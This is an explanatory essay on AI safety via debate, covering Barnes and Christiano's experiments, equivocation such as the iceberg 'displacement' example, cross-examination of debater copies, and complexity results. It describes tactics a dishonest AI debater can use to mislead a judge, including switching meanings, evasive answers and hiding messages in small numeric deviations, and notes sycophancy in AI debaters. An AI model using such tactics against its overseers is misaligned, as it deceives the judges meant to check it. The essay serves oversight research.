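Barnes and Christiano gave no figures for how well judges did with the meta-question, and there is reason to doubt that it works as well on harder subjects as on drug trials. Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to decide very small claims because they expected this to work better in unfamiliar fields than judging the overall strength of two large arguments. Asking which answer is better supported brings back some of that broader judgment.

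In the drug debate, one more round reduces the question to arithmetic. In the ice cube debate, the judge has to decide whether the water level falls because the ice shrinks and the air escapes. A judge who could work that out wouldn't have needed the debate, so the honest debater again has to find a smaller question, such as whether 28 cubic centimetres of the cube were above the water.

The dishonest debater can also use the meta-question against a good argument. Suppose the honest debater correctly says that drug A caused 40 adverse events per 100 patients and drug B caused 4. The dishonest debater can't dispute these rates, so she says they are misleading because researchers observed drug A's patients for much longer. This would be a good objection if they had followed A's patients for ten years and B's for one, since both drugs would then have caused 4 adverse events per 100 patients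 per year. If both trials lasted a year, the honest debater can point this out, but she can then suggest that A's patients were older, or that their doctors reported symptoms more carefully. He can't rule out all of these possibilities in advance in a 250-character argument.

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, argued that even a very simple mathematical model of debate captures the incentive to confuse the judge. They separately analysed debates in which each argument is independent evidence about the question, and debates in which the judge can take in only a limited amount of information. The drug figures aren't independent evidence, because the figure of 400 counts against drug B by itself but in B's favour once the judge knows about the 10,000 patients. So when a judge can take in only a few facts, hearing one more true fact may leave them further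 from the right answer.

A commenter on Barnes and colleagues' write-up predicted that a debater cornered on a point would start arguing that the point was irrelevant. Competitive debaters already have specialised arguments of this kind. In American policy debate, a "topicality" argument is about whether the other side's plan falls under the motion, and a "kritik" attacks the assumptions behind the other side's case. A former competitor calls these discussions "ridiculous" in *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, and says this is to be expected because policy debate is a game. AI debaters rewarded only for winning would have the same reason to argue this way.

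A dispute about relevance may also need its own recursion. The round about the meta-question contains new claims, and the dishonest debater can ask whether they support the honest debater's answer. If he adds the missing step, she can ask whether the longer argument is enough. Logically, this never has to stop, because each time he adds a premise, she can ask whether the premises are now sufficient.

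In practice, the recursion stops when the judge finds the step obvious. A judge who understands percentages may need only one extra round to see why the drug counts are misleading, but one who has never studied physics may need several before any step about floating ice seems obvious, and the debate may reach its depth limit first. Recursion payments make it expensive for the dishonest debater to keep raising doubts about relevance, but the honest debater also has to pay when he needs another round to explain a step.

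### Giving both sides a case to build

Debate is harder for the honest debater if the judge already sees the problem in the dishonest debater's terms. Barnes and colleagues noticed that the honest debater seemed to do worse when he could only attack a compelling case made by his opponent than when he made the case and she attacked it. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, was concerned more generally about the balance between attack and defence, a known issue in policy debate. The team also worried that the first or last speaker might have an advantage.

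Because of these worries, structured debate makes both sides move at once, and each has to build a case as well as attack one.

Under these rules, the honest debater in the drug example presents his own case before he sees his opponent's. While she writes that A had 40 adverse events and B had 400, he writes that A had 40 per 100 patients and B had 4 per 100. He doesn't have to anticipate her trick, and the judge sees both comparisons from the start. If he could only attack her case, the judge would first hear about the number of patients as an objection to an argument that already seemed convincing.

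Some evidence also supports having both sides move at once. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) used simultaneous turns because Carro and colleagues had found in 2025 that speaking in sequence can bias the judge towards the second speaker. This is a reason to avoid giving either debater the last word, but it isn't evidence that judges will choose the right framework when they see two.

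The judge still has to make that choice, and the two frameworks may not be equally easy to understand. A dishonest debater can choose whichever one makes her answer look most natural, but the honest debater needs one that leads to the right answer. With the ice cube, the dishonest debater only has to add two volumes, while the honest debater has to explain why a floating object displaces its own weight of water, and each has 250 characters.

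Because the debaters move simultaneously, the honest debater also can't tailor his opening argument to the dishonest debater's. If she sets up the problem in a way he hadn't considered, he can object later in the round, but his own case may not deal with it. The 2019 rules also let her choose which challenged objection to debate next, so if there are several, she can avoid the one about her framework and make him defend another part of his case.

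An honest debater may be sure that a framework is wrong without being able to show why. In the comments on Barnes and Christiano's update, a reader suggested that he could respond to a suspicious set of arguments by starting a debate about whether it was suspicious. The reply agreed that this was "the obvious next step", but warned that his reasons might be hard to justify to a judge. Someone who has solved a lot of physics problems may feel that one approach will get messy and another will be cleaner. The exchange was about arguments so complicated that neither debater can find the flaw, but the same thing could happen with a choice of framework. A physicist may know from experience to start from weights instead of volumes well before they can explain to a layperson what goes wrong with volumes.

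## What happens when a debater changes what a term means?

In a structured debate, a debater commits to particular words but can still decide later what they meant. Barnes and colleagues tried to stop evasion with several rigid formats, including formal styles of argument and commitments made in advance, and ran into this problem with all of them. When they tried to hold the dishonest debater to a specific claim, she could often interpret it however suited her at that point in the argument.

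Equivocation is using one term in two senses within an argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives an example: no child should work, every person is a child of someone, so no one should work. If an opponent challenges the premises, the speaker can defend the first by talking about ten-year-olds in factories and the second by pointing out that everyone has parents.

Barnes and colleagues described the general form. The dishonest debater wants to establish a false conclusion, Y, and argues that:

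1. X is true.
2. X implies Y.

Suppose a dishonest debater argues that X is true and that X implies Y, but X has two reasonable meanings. Under the first meaning, X is true but doesn't imply Y. Under the second, X implies Y but is false. The argument fails either way, but the honest debater has to choose one of the two steps to challenge. If he challenges the claim that X is true, the dishonest debater says she meant the first meaning. If he challenges the claim that X implies Y, she says she meant the second. Because she chooses the meaning after he chooses the step, she only ever has to defend a true claim.

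Which step is false here depends on a choice the dishonest debater hasn't made yet, whereas in the invoice debate the false figure stayed false whatever the dishonest debater said later. The meta-question doesn't solve this either, because it lets the honest debater challenge an inference that his opponent left unstated, but an equivocating debater states her inference openly and can defend it.

### The iceberg's displacement

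One of the team's physics debates was about an iceberg with a large air bubble inside, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases (claim X), so the water spills over (claim Y).

Suppose the iceberg contains 900 grams of ice and the tub is full to the brim. By Archimedes' principle, the iceberg always displaces 900 cubic centimetres of water. At first, ice displaces 750 of these and air displaces 150. Then the air escapes, water takes its place, and the iceberg sinks until 900 cubic centimetres of ice are below the surface. More ice is now under water, but the total displacement hasn't changed, so nothing spills.

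| Meaning of "the iceberg's displacement" | Before | After | Does it increase? | Would an increase make the tub overflow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice and air below the waterline | 900 | 900 | No | Yes |
| Ice alone below the waterline | 750 | 900 | Yes | Not necessarily |

If the honest debater denies that the displacement increases, his opponent can correctly reply that the volume of ice below the waterline has grown from 750 to 900 cubic centimetres. If he instead denies that an increase would make the water spill, she can reply, also correctly, that a full tub must overflow when the iceberg as a whole takes up more room in it.

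When a term has only two senses, a debater can ask which one his opponent means before he decides what to challenge. If she says "ice and air", he challenges the first step, and if she says "only ice", he challenges the second. Barnes and colleagues accepted that this would work, but found that "displacement" had more than two reasonable meanings.

Suppose she answers that she means the displacement due to the ice alone. That could mean the volume of ice below the waterline, which rises from 750 to 900, or the amount of water that the weight of the ice pushes aside, which is 900 throughout. Her answer is direct, but it still leaves her a different meaning to use at each step. He could ask about weight next, but that can mean either the iceberg's mass times gravity or the force with which it presses down, which is slightly smaller because the air it displaces holds it up a little.

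Most of these distinctions make no practical difference to the water level, but each takes a question and an answer to clear up. If the debaters run out of space before clearing them all up, she can still choose between meanings. The team eventually addressed this with cross-examination, in which the question goes to a copy of her that doesn't know which step he challenged.

### The motte and the bailey

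Barnes and colleagues compared this tactic to the "motte and bailey", a name from Shackel's *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology* (2005). In a medieval motte-and-bailey castle, the bailey is pleasant land behind a ditch, and the motte is a mound with a dank but strong stone tower. The defenders retreat to the tower when attackers press them hard, and return to the land when the attackers give up. Shackel accused several postmodernist writers of making exciting claims, retreating to dull ones under criticism, and returning to the exciting ones afterwards.

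The comparison isn't exact. Shackel later explained on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics that a motte-and-bailey doctrine is a set of claims rather than an argument, so strictly it isn't a fallacy. It also isn't strictly equivocation, because its supporters can usually retreat from the bold claims to the safe ones without changing the meaning of any word. Different people may even defend different parts of it.

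The debater's tactic is closer to what Shackel called a Troll's Truism, an ambiguous statement that makes an exciting falsehood seem plausible because the same words also express a trivial truth. His example on the blog is "morality is socially constructed". The claim sounds like radical relativism until the speaker explains that by "morality" they mean only people's beliefs about right and wrong.

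The dishonest debater is also in a stronger position than the people in a motte-and-bailey castle, who must eventually leave their one safe place to get what they want. She has a safe answer at each step and never has to return to her bold claim, because whoever wins the last round wins the whole debate. Shackel thought that identifying a motte-and-bailey doctrine was "invariably fatal" to it, since people who know the doctrine can then see the pattern for themselves, but a judge who has only just learned the word "displacement" may not see it.

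Shackel's way of exposing a change of meaning would work on the iceberg argument, though. The philosopher Michel Foucault had defined truth as a system of procedures for producing and circulating statements. Shackel replaced the word "truth" with that definition throughout a passage by Foucault, and striking claims about truth became ordinary observations about institutions. The honest debater could likewise replace "displacement" with "the volume of ice below the waterline". The dishonest argument would then be that this volume increases, so the water spills over, and the honest debater could reply that the extra ice only takes the place of the air. But the dishonest debater, unlike Foucault, hasn't given a definition.

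### Why equivocation is different from vagueness

A term is vague if it has borderline cases. "Child" is ambiguous because it can mean either a young person or anyone's son or daughter. In the first sense it is also vague, because childhood doesn't end at an exact age. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a speaker can resolve an ambiguity by saying which sense they meant, but can't resolve a borderline case that way. Someone who announces that "child" means anyone under eighteen is adopting a special definition for some purpose rather than reporting what the word already meant.

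Both senses of "displacement" in the table are precise, so asking the dishonest debater for a precise definition may not hinder her. She has two exact answers and has to give only one at a time. If the term were vague, even an honest debater might have no exact answer.

A claim can also leave out details without being ambiguous. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011), someone says they are going to visit one of their sisters. The meaning is clear even though they haven't said which sister. Similarly, an honest debater who says that floating ice displaces its own weight of water doesn't need to mention the shape of the ice.

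### Why the judge can't punish all ambiguity

If debaters lost whenever they used an ambiguous term, the honest debater would lose too. He might say that the iceberg's displacement stays the same, so the water doesn't spill. This is true if "displacement" means ice and air together, and false if it means ice alone. He and his opponent both use the phrase without defining it, but his whole argument, unlike hers, works in one of the senses.

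A change of meaning may be harmless. A commenter on Barnes and colleagues' write-up imagined a correct argument in which x means 2 in one place and 4 in another because the speaker has squared it, and expected the context to make this clear. But the judge has to understand what each step of the argument requires to tell a harmless change from a misleading one, and they may not if the subject is unfamiliar.

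The honest debater could define all his terms if he had enough space. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that speakers of any natural language can specify any meaning they want. But under the 2019 rules, a claim and its support had to fit into 250 characters. A debater might write, "By 'the iceberg's displacement' I mean the total volume of ice and trapped air below the waterline, not counting any water that has flowed into the hole." That definition takes up about 150 characters, which leaves only about 100 for the argument. The judge may also need an explanation of why the water in the hole doesn't count.

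The rules let debaters label a piece of text with a number and refer back to it, and the judge could trust that the number stood for exactly those words. This saves space and prevents misquotation, but it doesn't show that the words still have the same meaning.

The honest debater can also point out the switch. He might say that his opponent first used the increase in displacement to argue that the water spills over, which is true only if the total increases, but is now defending only an increase in the ice's share. Barnes and colleagues' version of this reply is about 220 characters long, and to follow it, the judge has to compare two rounds and keep both senses in mind. They found that this kind of reply didn't seem to work reliably. They also thought that volume and displacement were relatively easy concepts for judges, and expected the problem to get much worse with less familiar ones.

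Asking for clarification can make an honest debater look evasive. Aristotle observed in *Sophistical Refutations* that people who notice an ambiguity often hesitate to point it out because they don't want to seem obstructive, and then find that the argument depended on it. He thought they shouldn't hesitate. But in the debate about uneven ice, the dishonest debater stalled by asking what a clear question meant. A judge who has learned to distrust such requests may also distrust them when they come from the honest debater.

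He may have no good alternative. If his opponent asks whether the iceberg's displacement increases when the air escapes, he would seem to concede her first step by answering "yes", but if he answers "no", she can point to the extra 150 cubic centimetres of ice below the surface. *Sophistical Refutations* advises against giving a simple yes or no to an ambiguous question like this one, because it is really more than one question.

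Recursion makes this worse by separating claims from the context that shows what they mean. In the original argument, the words "so the water spills over" show that "displacement" means the total, since only an increase in the total would cause a spill. If the next round is only about whether the iceberg's displacement increases, the claim no longer includes those words. The judge may naturally take "displacement" to mean that of the ice alone, which does increase as the ice sinks lower.

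The word "between" caused the same problem in the prime-number debate, where the dishonest debater counted 5 in both halves of the range. A judge can look back at earlier rounds to see which meaning the argument depends on. But the more they have to read and remember, the less they gain from narrowing the debate to one small claim.

### When the original question is unclear

Sometimes the debaters don't agree on what the original question means. While preparing dishonest arguments, Barnes and colleagues found that several promising physics questions left out important details, and that a different answer could reasonably be defended. For example, a question about melting ice may not say whether the water is fresh or salty. The team hoped to fix most of these questions by changing the set-up, but even a long explanation could leave a question ambiguous.

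In the later experiments, Barnes and Christiano added a "question-definer", a person who gave binding answers when the debaters asked what the question meant. The question-definer saw the debaters' queries about the wording, but not the debate or the correct answer. They could read other problems from the same set to learn which simplifications were normal, and were supposed to know no more physics than the judge. Presumably, these restrictions were meant to stop them from favouring one debater or interpreting the question to fit an answer they already knew.

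This doesn't help with equivocation, because an independent person can decide whether the water in the question is fresh but can't know what a debater meant by "displacement" in her own argument. Barnes and Christiano treated the two problems separately because they thought disputes about the original question were mostly an artifact of their experiments, and they didn't want debates about physics to turn into debates about the wording of a puzzle.

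Outside an experiment, the person asking the question could explain what they meant, but this may not settle everything. In the comments on Barnes and colleagues' write-up, a member of the team was fairly comfortable with defining a debater's question by how that debater would have explained it at the time. They were less sure how to define the question that starts the debate, whose meaning might depend on things the person asking doesn't yet know. Another commenter gave the example of whether viruses are alive. There may be no right answer, because "alive" is vague, and people can sometimes drop such a question once they understand the details. But someone who asks which of two actions is right still has to choose one, even if "right" is just as vague.

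## Can cross-examination hold a debater to one meaning?

The dishonest debater in the iceberg debate hears which step her opponent is challenging before she decides what "displacement" means. Barnes and colleagues' remedy, which came out of a conversation with Chelsea Voss, withholds that information. The system saves a copy of a debater when she makes a statement. Her opponent can question the copy later, and the copy doesn't know how the debate has gone since the statement.

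Language models make it easy to question a debater as it was earlier in the debate, which is impossible with people. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that this only requires running the same model again with the later messages removed from its input, so nothing needs to be stored.

Under the 2019 rules, a debater can cross-examine instead of making an argument. The debater picks an earlier claim, objection or answer and writes a question of up to 200 characters. A copy of whoever wrote that text, taken just after they wrote it, replies in up to 200 characters. The debater can ask the same question about ten times, to copies that can't communicate with each other, and then chooses one answer to show the judge. The rest of the questioning happens outside the main debate and takes up none of the judge's time.

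American policy debate also has three minutes of cross-examination after each opening speech, and *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* recommends cross-examination for AI debaters. But policy debaters question a live opponent who has heard everything said so far. Questioning her may expose a bad citation, but she can still choose whichever meaning suits her at the time.

### Why the copy must not know what happened next

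Suppose a claim is true in one sense but supports the dishonest debater's conclusion only in another. The honest debater can ask copies of the dishonest debater which sense was meant. The copies don't know whether he will challenge the claim or the inference from it, so they can't pick the sense that avoids his challenge. If they all give the same answer, he challenges whichever step fails in that sense. If their answers vary, he can show the judge one that contradicts what the dishonest debater is saying now.

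A commenter on Barnes and colleagues' write-up worried that a copy of the dishonest debater might predict the rest of the debate and fit its answer to it. That would be a problem if the honest debater had already committed to attacking one step, but a correct prediction doesn't help the dishonest debater if he asks before he chooses. If the copy expects him to attack the claim and gives the sense in which the claim is true, he can attack the inference instead. He also has to word the question neutrally, or the copy may guess his plans from it.

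In the main debate, a debater might run out of space before clearing up every meaning. If he questions copies instead, he can ask as many questions as he needs and show the judge only the exchange that matters. He can even question a copy about its own answer.

Barnes and colleagues also expected that debaters could use copies to make each other take a position on a question at any point, and to agree on a set of claims before the main debate starts. In the debate about uneven ice, for example, the honest debater could have asked a copy whether the water level depends on how the density varies. If it said no, he could have quoted that answer when they came to the bubble.

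### What does "between 5 and 10" mean?

In the prime-number debate, the dishonest debater reaches a false total of 5 primes up to 10 by claiming 3 up to 5 and 2 "between 5 and 10". The second count is right only if "between" includes 5.

| Does "between 5 and 10" include 5? | Primes in the range | Is her count of 2 right? | Can she add the two counts together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 and 7 | Yes | No, because they both include 5 |
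| No | 7 | No | Yes |

Without cross-examination, she can use both meanings. If the honest debater objects that there is only one prime between 5 and 10, she says that the range includes 5. If he objects that her two counts don't add up to the number of primes up to 10, she says that the range starts after 5.

In the example, before objecting to anything, he asks her what "between 5 and 10" means in terms of <, > and =. She replies that it means more than 5 and at most 10. Her two ranges now fit together without overlapping, but her count of 2 is wrong, so he objects to the count and the debate moves to that claim. The judge then only has to check the numbers from 6 to 10. If she had included 5, he would have accepted the count and challenged the structure of her argument instead.

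The judge doesn't see this exchange when it happens. He only needs to show it if she later tries to change the definition.

### Three replies about the iceberg

"Displacement" is harder, because a debater can't define it with three symbols. As air escapes from the iceberg, more ice sinks below the waterline, but the total displacement stays the same. Barnes and colleagues suggested asking a copy of the dishonest debater whether "the iceberg's displacement" means the ice and air below the waterline or only the ice.

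If the copies usually answer "only the ice", the honest debater accepts that the displacement increases and challenges the claim that this makes the water spill over. If they usually answer "the ice and air", he challenges the claim that the displacement increases, because the air escapes instead of sinking lower in the water. In both cases he can quote their answer if she switches to the other meaning.

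The copies may also refuse to answer, or reply that neither option is right. Barnes and colleagues hoped that the questioner could then rephrase the question to address the copies' complaints, and eventually show the judge a plainly unhelpful answer. They wrote an example debate only for the case in which the copies say "only the ice".

Putting the same question to several copies of her matters when she has no settled meaning. If each copy answers "only the ice" 70% of the time and "the ice and air" 30% of the time, asking ten copies will produce both answers about 97% of the time. He can then show the judge a copy that gave the other answer, whichever meaning she adopts later.

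### A computation too large to describe

One question can settle what a debater means by "between", but some ideas have far more possible meanings than a debater could ask about. Barnes and colleagues illustrated this case with a program that runs for 2⁴⁰ steps, about a trillion, and has a memory of a million bits (ones and zeros). The dishonest debater falsely claims that the memory ends up in state C. The judge can read only a few thousand characters, so nobody can show them a complete state.

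If the states were short, she could say exactly what the memory contained halfway through, and the honest debater could narrow the debate as he does with primes. After forty rounds they would be arguing about a single step.

With a million bits, she can only describe the halfway state loosely, for example by saying the program has sorted most of a list. This isn't a serious problem in the first round. Barnes and colleagues assumed that exactly one halfway state follows from the starting state and exactly one leads to C. These two states differ in at least one bit, so he asks her for that bit and learns from her answer which half to challenge.

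A round or two later, the states at the start, middle and end of the disputed stretch are all described only loosely. A description that leaves 300 bits open fits 2³⁰⁰ different states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Many readings of the middle description may follow from some reading of the earlier one, and many may lead to some reading of the later one, even if none does both. She can then choose a reading that follows from the start if he challenges the first half, or one that leads to the end if he challenges the second. This is the same trick as with "displacement", but with too many possible readings for any practical number of clarifying questions to stop it.

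### How copies fix a state

With cross-examination, the honest debater can ask a copy from the start of the debate for any bit of the memory at any step. Suppose that for every bit, the copies give one answer, 0 or 1, more than half of the time. Together, these answers describe the complete memory at every step, although nobody has written it down and the dishonest debater may never have worked it out.

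This history of the computation ends in a false state, so it must break the program's rules somewhere. The honest debater finds the faulty step and, in every round, challenges the half that contains it. He can do this even if his opponent describes the intermediate states vaguely, because he relies on her copies' answers instead of her descriptions.

At the end they disagree about one step, which involves only a few bits of memory, so she can state them all for the judge to read. If she gives the same values as her copies would, the judge can see that the step breaks the rules. If she gives a different value for some bit, he asks ten copies of her from the start of the debate about it. Each has a better than even chance of contradicting her, so the chance that at least one does is more than 99.9%.

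Barnes and colleagues worked through only this case. Copies that chose each bit by coin toss would leave no usual answer to rely on, but they would contradict one another as soon as he repeated a question.

The argument requires the honest debater to know, without asking, what the copies would answer about a trillion states of a million bits each. Barnes and colleagues justified this by saying that both debaters are copies of the same model, so each knows everything the other knows. A commenter objected that if he and a copy of himself were racing to solve different puzzles, he would spend all his time on his own puzzle and know little about the copy's progress. The reply, given with a fair amount of uncertainty, was that the debaters could share their internal activations (the intermediate results of the model's calculations) as well as its weights. This would make them closer to one model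 that the system consults twice.

### From PSPACE to NEXP

Barnes and Christiano claimed that cross-examination extends the 2018 result from PSPACE to NEXP, again for debaters with unlimited computing power. NEXP contains the problems whose solutions an algorithm can verify in exponential time, so a solution may be exponentially long. It includes all of PSPACE, and most theorists believe it also includes many other problems.

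Cross-examination extends debate in this way because copies of a debater can stand in for a document too long to write. An honest debater can't show the judge an exponentially long proof, but his copies can reproduce any line of it. His opponent names a line that she says is wrong, and the judge checks it. Barnes and Christiano originally concluded from this that debate could reward a correct answer whenever there was an argument for it, of any length, in which a person could understand each step.

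The result applies to perfect play. Evan Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) spells out the assumptions, which are that the human reliably solves any problem in P and nothing harder, that the trained models can be arbitrarily powerful, and that training finds the best possible strategy. It lists debate with cross-examination separately from ordinary debate because cross-examination lets debate solve harder problems. The human trusts the answer without verifying it, because a perfect player would have given the right one.

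A commenter on Hubinger's post objected that no physical machine is likely to solve problems outside P efficiently, so a proof about perfect players doesn't show that a real trained system is safe. Another replied that the human in such proofs was only an analogy, and that it is still useful to know what would happen with perfect play. The objection seems right about safety. But the 2018 method works only if the judge can read each state, and the proof does show that cross-examination removes that requirement.

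Brown-Cohen and colleagues later proved a more modest theorem that doesn't require the honest debater to have unlimited computing power. One debater writes out every step of a computation, the other names a step she says is wrong, and the judge reads only that step and the earlier ones it depends on. The honest debater does little more work than running the computation once. The judge's work grows with the memory the computation uses if there is no cross-examination, but with cross-examination it depends mainly on the length of a single question to a human, and the number of such questions stays fixed however long the computation is.

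But the theorem covers only computations that a person could have checked in full, given enough time, which is a much smaller class than NEXP. It also concerns written steps with exact rules, so it doesn't show that a copy's account of what it meant by "displacement" will settle an argument about icebergs.

### Replacing the copies with people

Barnes and colleagues used human debaters, so they needed rules that would give people the same incentives. One rule was backtracking, which applies when the dishonest debater answers a question in a way her opponent didn't expect. The debate returns to the round the question was about, she confirms how she will answer, and they replay from there with her answer fixed, so he can make different choices. Once they get through a debate without backtracking, each has been able to predict every answer that mattered, which has the same effect as making them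 commit to their answers in advance.

This depends on good faith. A debater who is about to lose could keep the debate going forever by repeatedly asking to go back. The debaters also have to explain what they mean to each other well enough that surprises are rare. Barnes and colleagues thought it was fine to assume good faith because they were trying to imitate a mechanism that should work for machines without it.

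The other arrangement used teams of two. One member of each team leaves the room, and the other two debate. They write notes about what they mean, which both of them can read but the judge can't. Suppose the honest debater suspects that his opponent has fitted an answer to what happened later. He can challenge it:

1. The opponent's partner reads the debate and the notes up to the point that the question was about, and answers the same question.
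2. The honest debater's partner reads the whole debate and both answers, and guesses which one came from the opponent's partner.
3. If the guess is right, the honest team wins the debate.

If she has changed her meaning, the two answers should differ in a way that his partner can recognise. A commenter compared this to a game in which one player thinks of a word and the other asks questions to guess it. The first player can cheat by changing the word whenever the other gets close. But if a partner who has seen only the early notes may have to name the word, the first player's sensible strategy is to choose one at the start and write it down.

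But another commenter saw a "fatal flaw" in the rules for challenges. A dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning can challenge an innocent answer. Her partner then guesses at random and is right half the time, so a baseless challenge raises her chance to 50%. The challenge also lets her partner read the whole debate, which gives her team an advantage if the partner has to take part again. Fixing this would require baseless challenges to fail almost every time.

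By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano had a simpler version that removed the guessing. The absent teammate reads the debate up to the original statement and then answers the opponent's questions about it. Debaters who want their teammates to answer well have to write clear notes.

Barnes and colleagues hadn't tested the teams when they first wrote about them. They reported that cross-examination "seems to help in practice" and looked promising in several examples, but gave no win rates with and without it. The 2020 update describes tests of the whole debate protocol with human judges and debaters, but gives no separate results for cross-examination or for either substitute. So the evidence that cross-examination works between people is the researchers' impression, which comes from people using a substitute for copies.

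### Honest copies may disagree too

Cross-examination can mistake honest debaters for dishonest ones, because it treats inconsistent answers as a sign of dishonesty and honest people also give them, especially to questions they have never thought about. One commenter suggested replacing the guess with a yes-or-no question to the debater and their partner, who would lose immediately if they disagreed. He recognized that a dishonest debater could then win by asking something obscure and irrelevant that two honest teammates might well answer differently, such as a sophisticated version of whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it.

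Another commenter noted that partners could protect themselves by always answering "yes". Reversing the question at random for one of them would prevent this, as long as they couldn't tell which version they had.

An honest debater's inconsistency is more dangerous when his opponent can ask a question ten times and show the judge only one answer. Suppose his copies give the same answer 95% of the time and a slightly different one otherwise. If his opponent asks ten times, she has about a 40% chance of getting at least one different answer, and she can show the judge only that one. This can't hurt an honest debater in the formal argument, because he always gives the correct bit. But a debater using ordinary language will sometimes phrase things badly, and 200 characters leave little room for qualifications.

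The 2019 rules don't require a debater to disclose how often the copies answered differently. Telling the judge that nine out of ten copies agreed would take little space, and it would expose this kind of selection and show when the copies' answers are split. But it wouldn't stop a dishonest debater from trying many wordings of a question until one gets a bad answer, and the judge would still have to decide whether the difference between answers matters. "Dog" and "canine" are different answers with the same meaning, but a layperson may not know whether "weight" and "force" mean different things in an argument about ice.

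In a comment on *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, David Africa wrote that AI debaters tend to be too sycophantic and eager to agree. Under cross-examination, an honest debater with this tendency might say yes to a leading question and give its opponent a damaging quotation.

### Copies that need to agree in secret

A dishonest debater does best if her opponent can't predict which meaning she will use. But her copies must all use the same one, or he can show that they contradict each other. Barnes and colleagues suspected that a game with these incentives has no equilibrium, that is, no combination of strategies that both sides would be content to keep. If so, training might never converge.

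They compared it to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are copies of each other. Teammates lose if they make different moves, and they can't agree on a move without the other team knowing it.

If one team always plays rock, the other can always play paper and win. If teammates each choose at random to avoid this, they match only a third of the time, and the other team can win seven games out of nine by always playing rock. But that team would then lose to paper, so at least one team always has a reason to change.

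The game does have an equilibrium in a weaker sense. When all four players choose at random, none can do better by changing alone. This doesn't help much in training, because a change to a model's weights changes all of its copies at once. In *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games*, Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026) study games between teams whose members share a goal but can't coordinate perfectly. They contrast these with two-player zero-sum games, for which the minimax theorem gives a tractable account of equilibrium. So adding copies to a debate may take away some of the theory that made a two-player game attractive.

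Training could still succeed. A dishonest strategy that keeps changing may lose to a stable honest one, since an honest debater has no need to be unpredictable. Barnes and colleagues worried about strange or unstable behaviour during training, but they reported no experiment on it.

### Answers that commit to nothing

A copy may avoid a contradiction by not committing to an answer. Asked whether a claim is true, it might reply that the question is badly framed and that the claim isn't really true or false. Barnes and colleagues thought this answer would put the dishonest debater at a disadvantage, because she could no longer use the claim in her own argument. If she tried, her opponent could show the judge that she had declined to endorse it.

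This works when the question is about a claim she needs. An honest debater can safely decline to endorse a claim he isn't using, so the rule doesn't punish everyone who rejects a badly framed question. The rule works less well when the question is about the meaning of a word she has already used. For example, she can say that she means "displacement" in the ordinary physical sense, which sounds like an answer but rules out almost nothing. The judge in these debates has to recognise the evasion without knowing how many senses the word has.

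Barnes and colleagues accepted that some dishonest strategy might defeat cross-examination, and expected such a strategy to combine evasion with inconsistency. They described as "hand-wavy" their argument that cross-examination would work on more serious ambiguity.

A debater who answers every question precisely can still choose what the judge learns. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) analysed one of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocols, in which a debater reports the probability of each step of an uncertain computation. The judge has to tolerate small errors in these reports, so a debater could report 75.1% instead of 75% to convey something about a hidden question that the debate isn't supposed to address. Each report passes inspection and she still wins the debate, but the amount of information she conveys this way can grow in proportion to the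 number of rounds.

Holland and colleagues propose checking for errors that persist over several rounds, which limits this tactic but gives the judge more work. Their analysis assumes exact numbers. With words, a debater has much more freedom to choose which true claims to make and in what order, and that freedom remains even if a copy of the debater faithfully confirms what she meant by each claim.

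### No test with language models

No published experiment up to October 2026 appears to have tested this kind of cross-examination with language models. Recent experiments have used simpler formats:

- In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o argued for and against factual claims over three rounds, in strict turns, before human judges.
- In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the instructions to the debaters describe three rounds of arguments and forbid them to concede.
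- In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), models argued about who was guilty in detective stories. Each side gave one speech to reconstruct the scene, one to argue its case and one to rebut the other side.

None of these formats lets a debater question an earlier version of the opponent. Omitting this questioning simplifies the experiments, and there is some resistance to borrowing procedures from human debate. Africa argued that additional roles and rules need a strong justification because they may make a protocol harder to analyse and weaken the benefits of self-play.

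A first test wouldn't require any training. Researchers could take existing debates, cut each transcript just after an ambiguous statement, and ask ten copies of the model what the statement meant. If copies defending correct answers contradict each other nearly as often as copies defending wrong ones, the judge can learn very little from a copy's quoted answer.

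## Should the judge ask which answer is true or which is better?

Cross-examination may establish what a debater meant, but a judge can understand a claim and still not know whether to call it true. Barnes and Christiano illustrated this with the sentence "The King of France is bald". France has no king. Bertrand Russell argued in 1905 that the sentence means there is exactly one king of France and he is bald, so it is false. P. F. Strawson replied in 1950 that someone who says this takes the king's existence for granted instead of asserting it. Because there is no king, he thought, the speaker hasn't said anything true or false.

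Russell and Strawson agreed on the facts about France. If a debater claims that the king of France is bald and her opponent objects that this is false, a judge who agrees with Russell will side with the opponent, but one who agrees with Strawson might not. Neither debater can settle the matter by producing more facts.

The same problem can come up in a debate about physics. Suppose the dishonest debater in the ice cube debate says that when the ice melts, the extra water that the bubble pushed aside flows back. The bubble never pushed any extra water aside. But if the honest debater calls her claim false, she can ask whether he thinks the extra water stays where it is, which he doesn't believe either.

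### Rival answers to the same question

Under the 2019 rules, each round started from a claim and an objection, and the judge decided whether the claim was "more accurate and helpful" with the objection than without it. The judge was already making a comparison, but the debaters were still arguing about a single claim. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano replaced the claims with questions. Each debater asks several sub-questions and answers them, and can propose an alternative to any of the opponent's answers. The judge then decides which answer is better.

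The debaters can now argue about what happens to the extra water when the ice melts. She answers that it flows back, so the level falls. He answers that there is no extra water, because the bubble makes the cube float higher without displacing more water. He is rejecting an assumption in the question, and the judge can prefer his answer without deciding whether hers is false or wrong in some other way.

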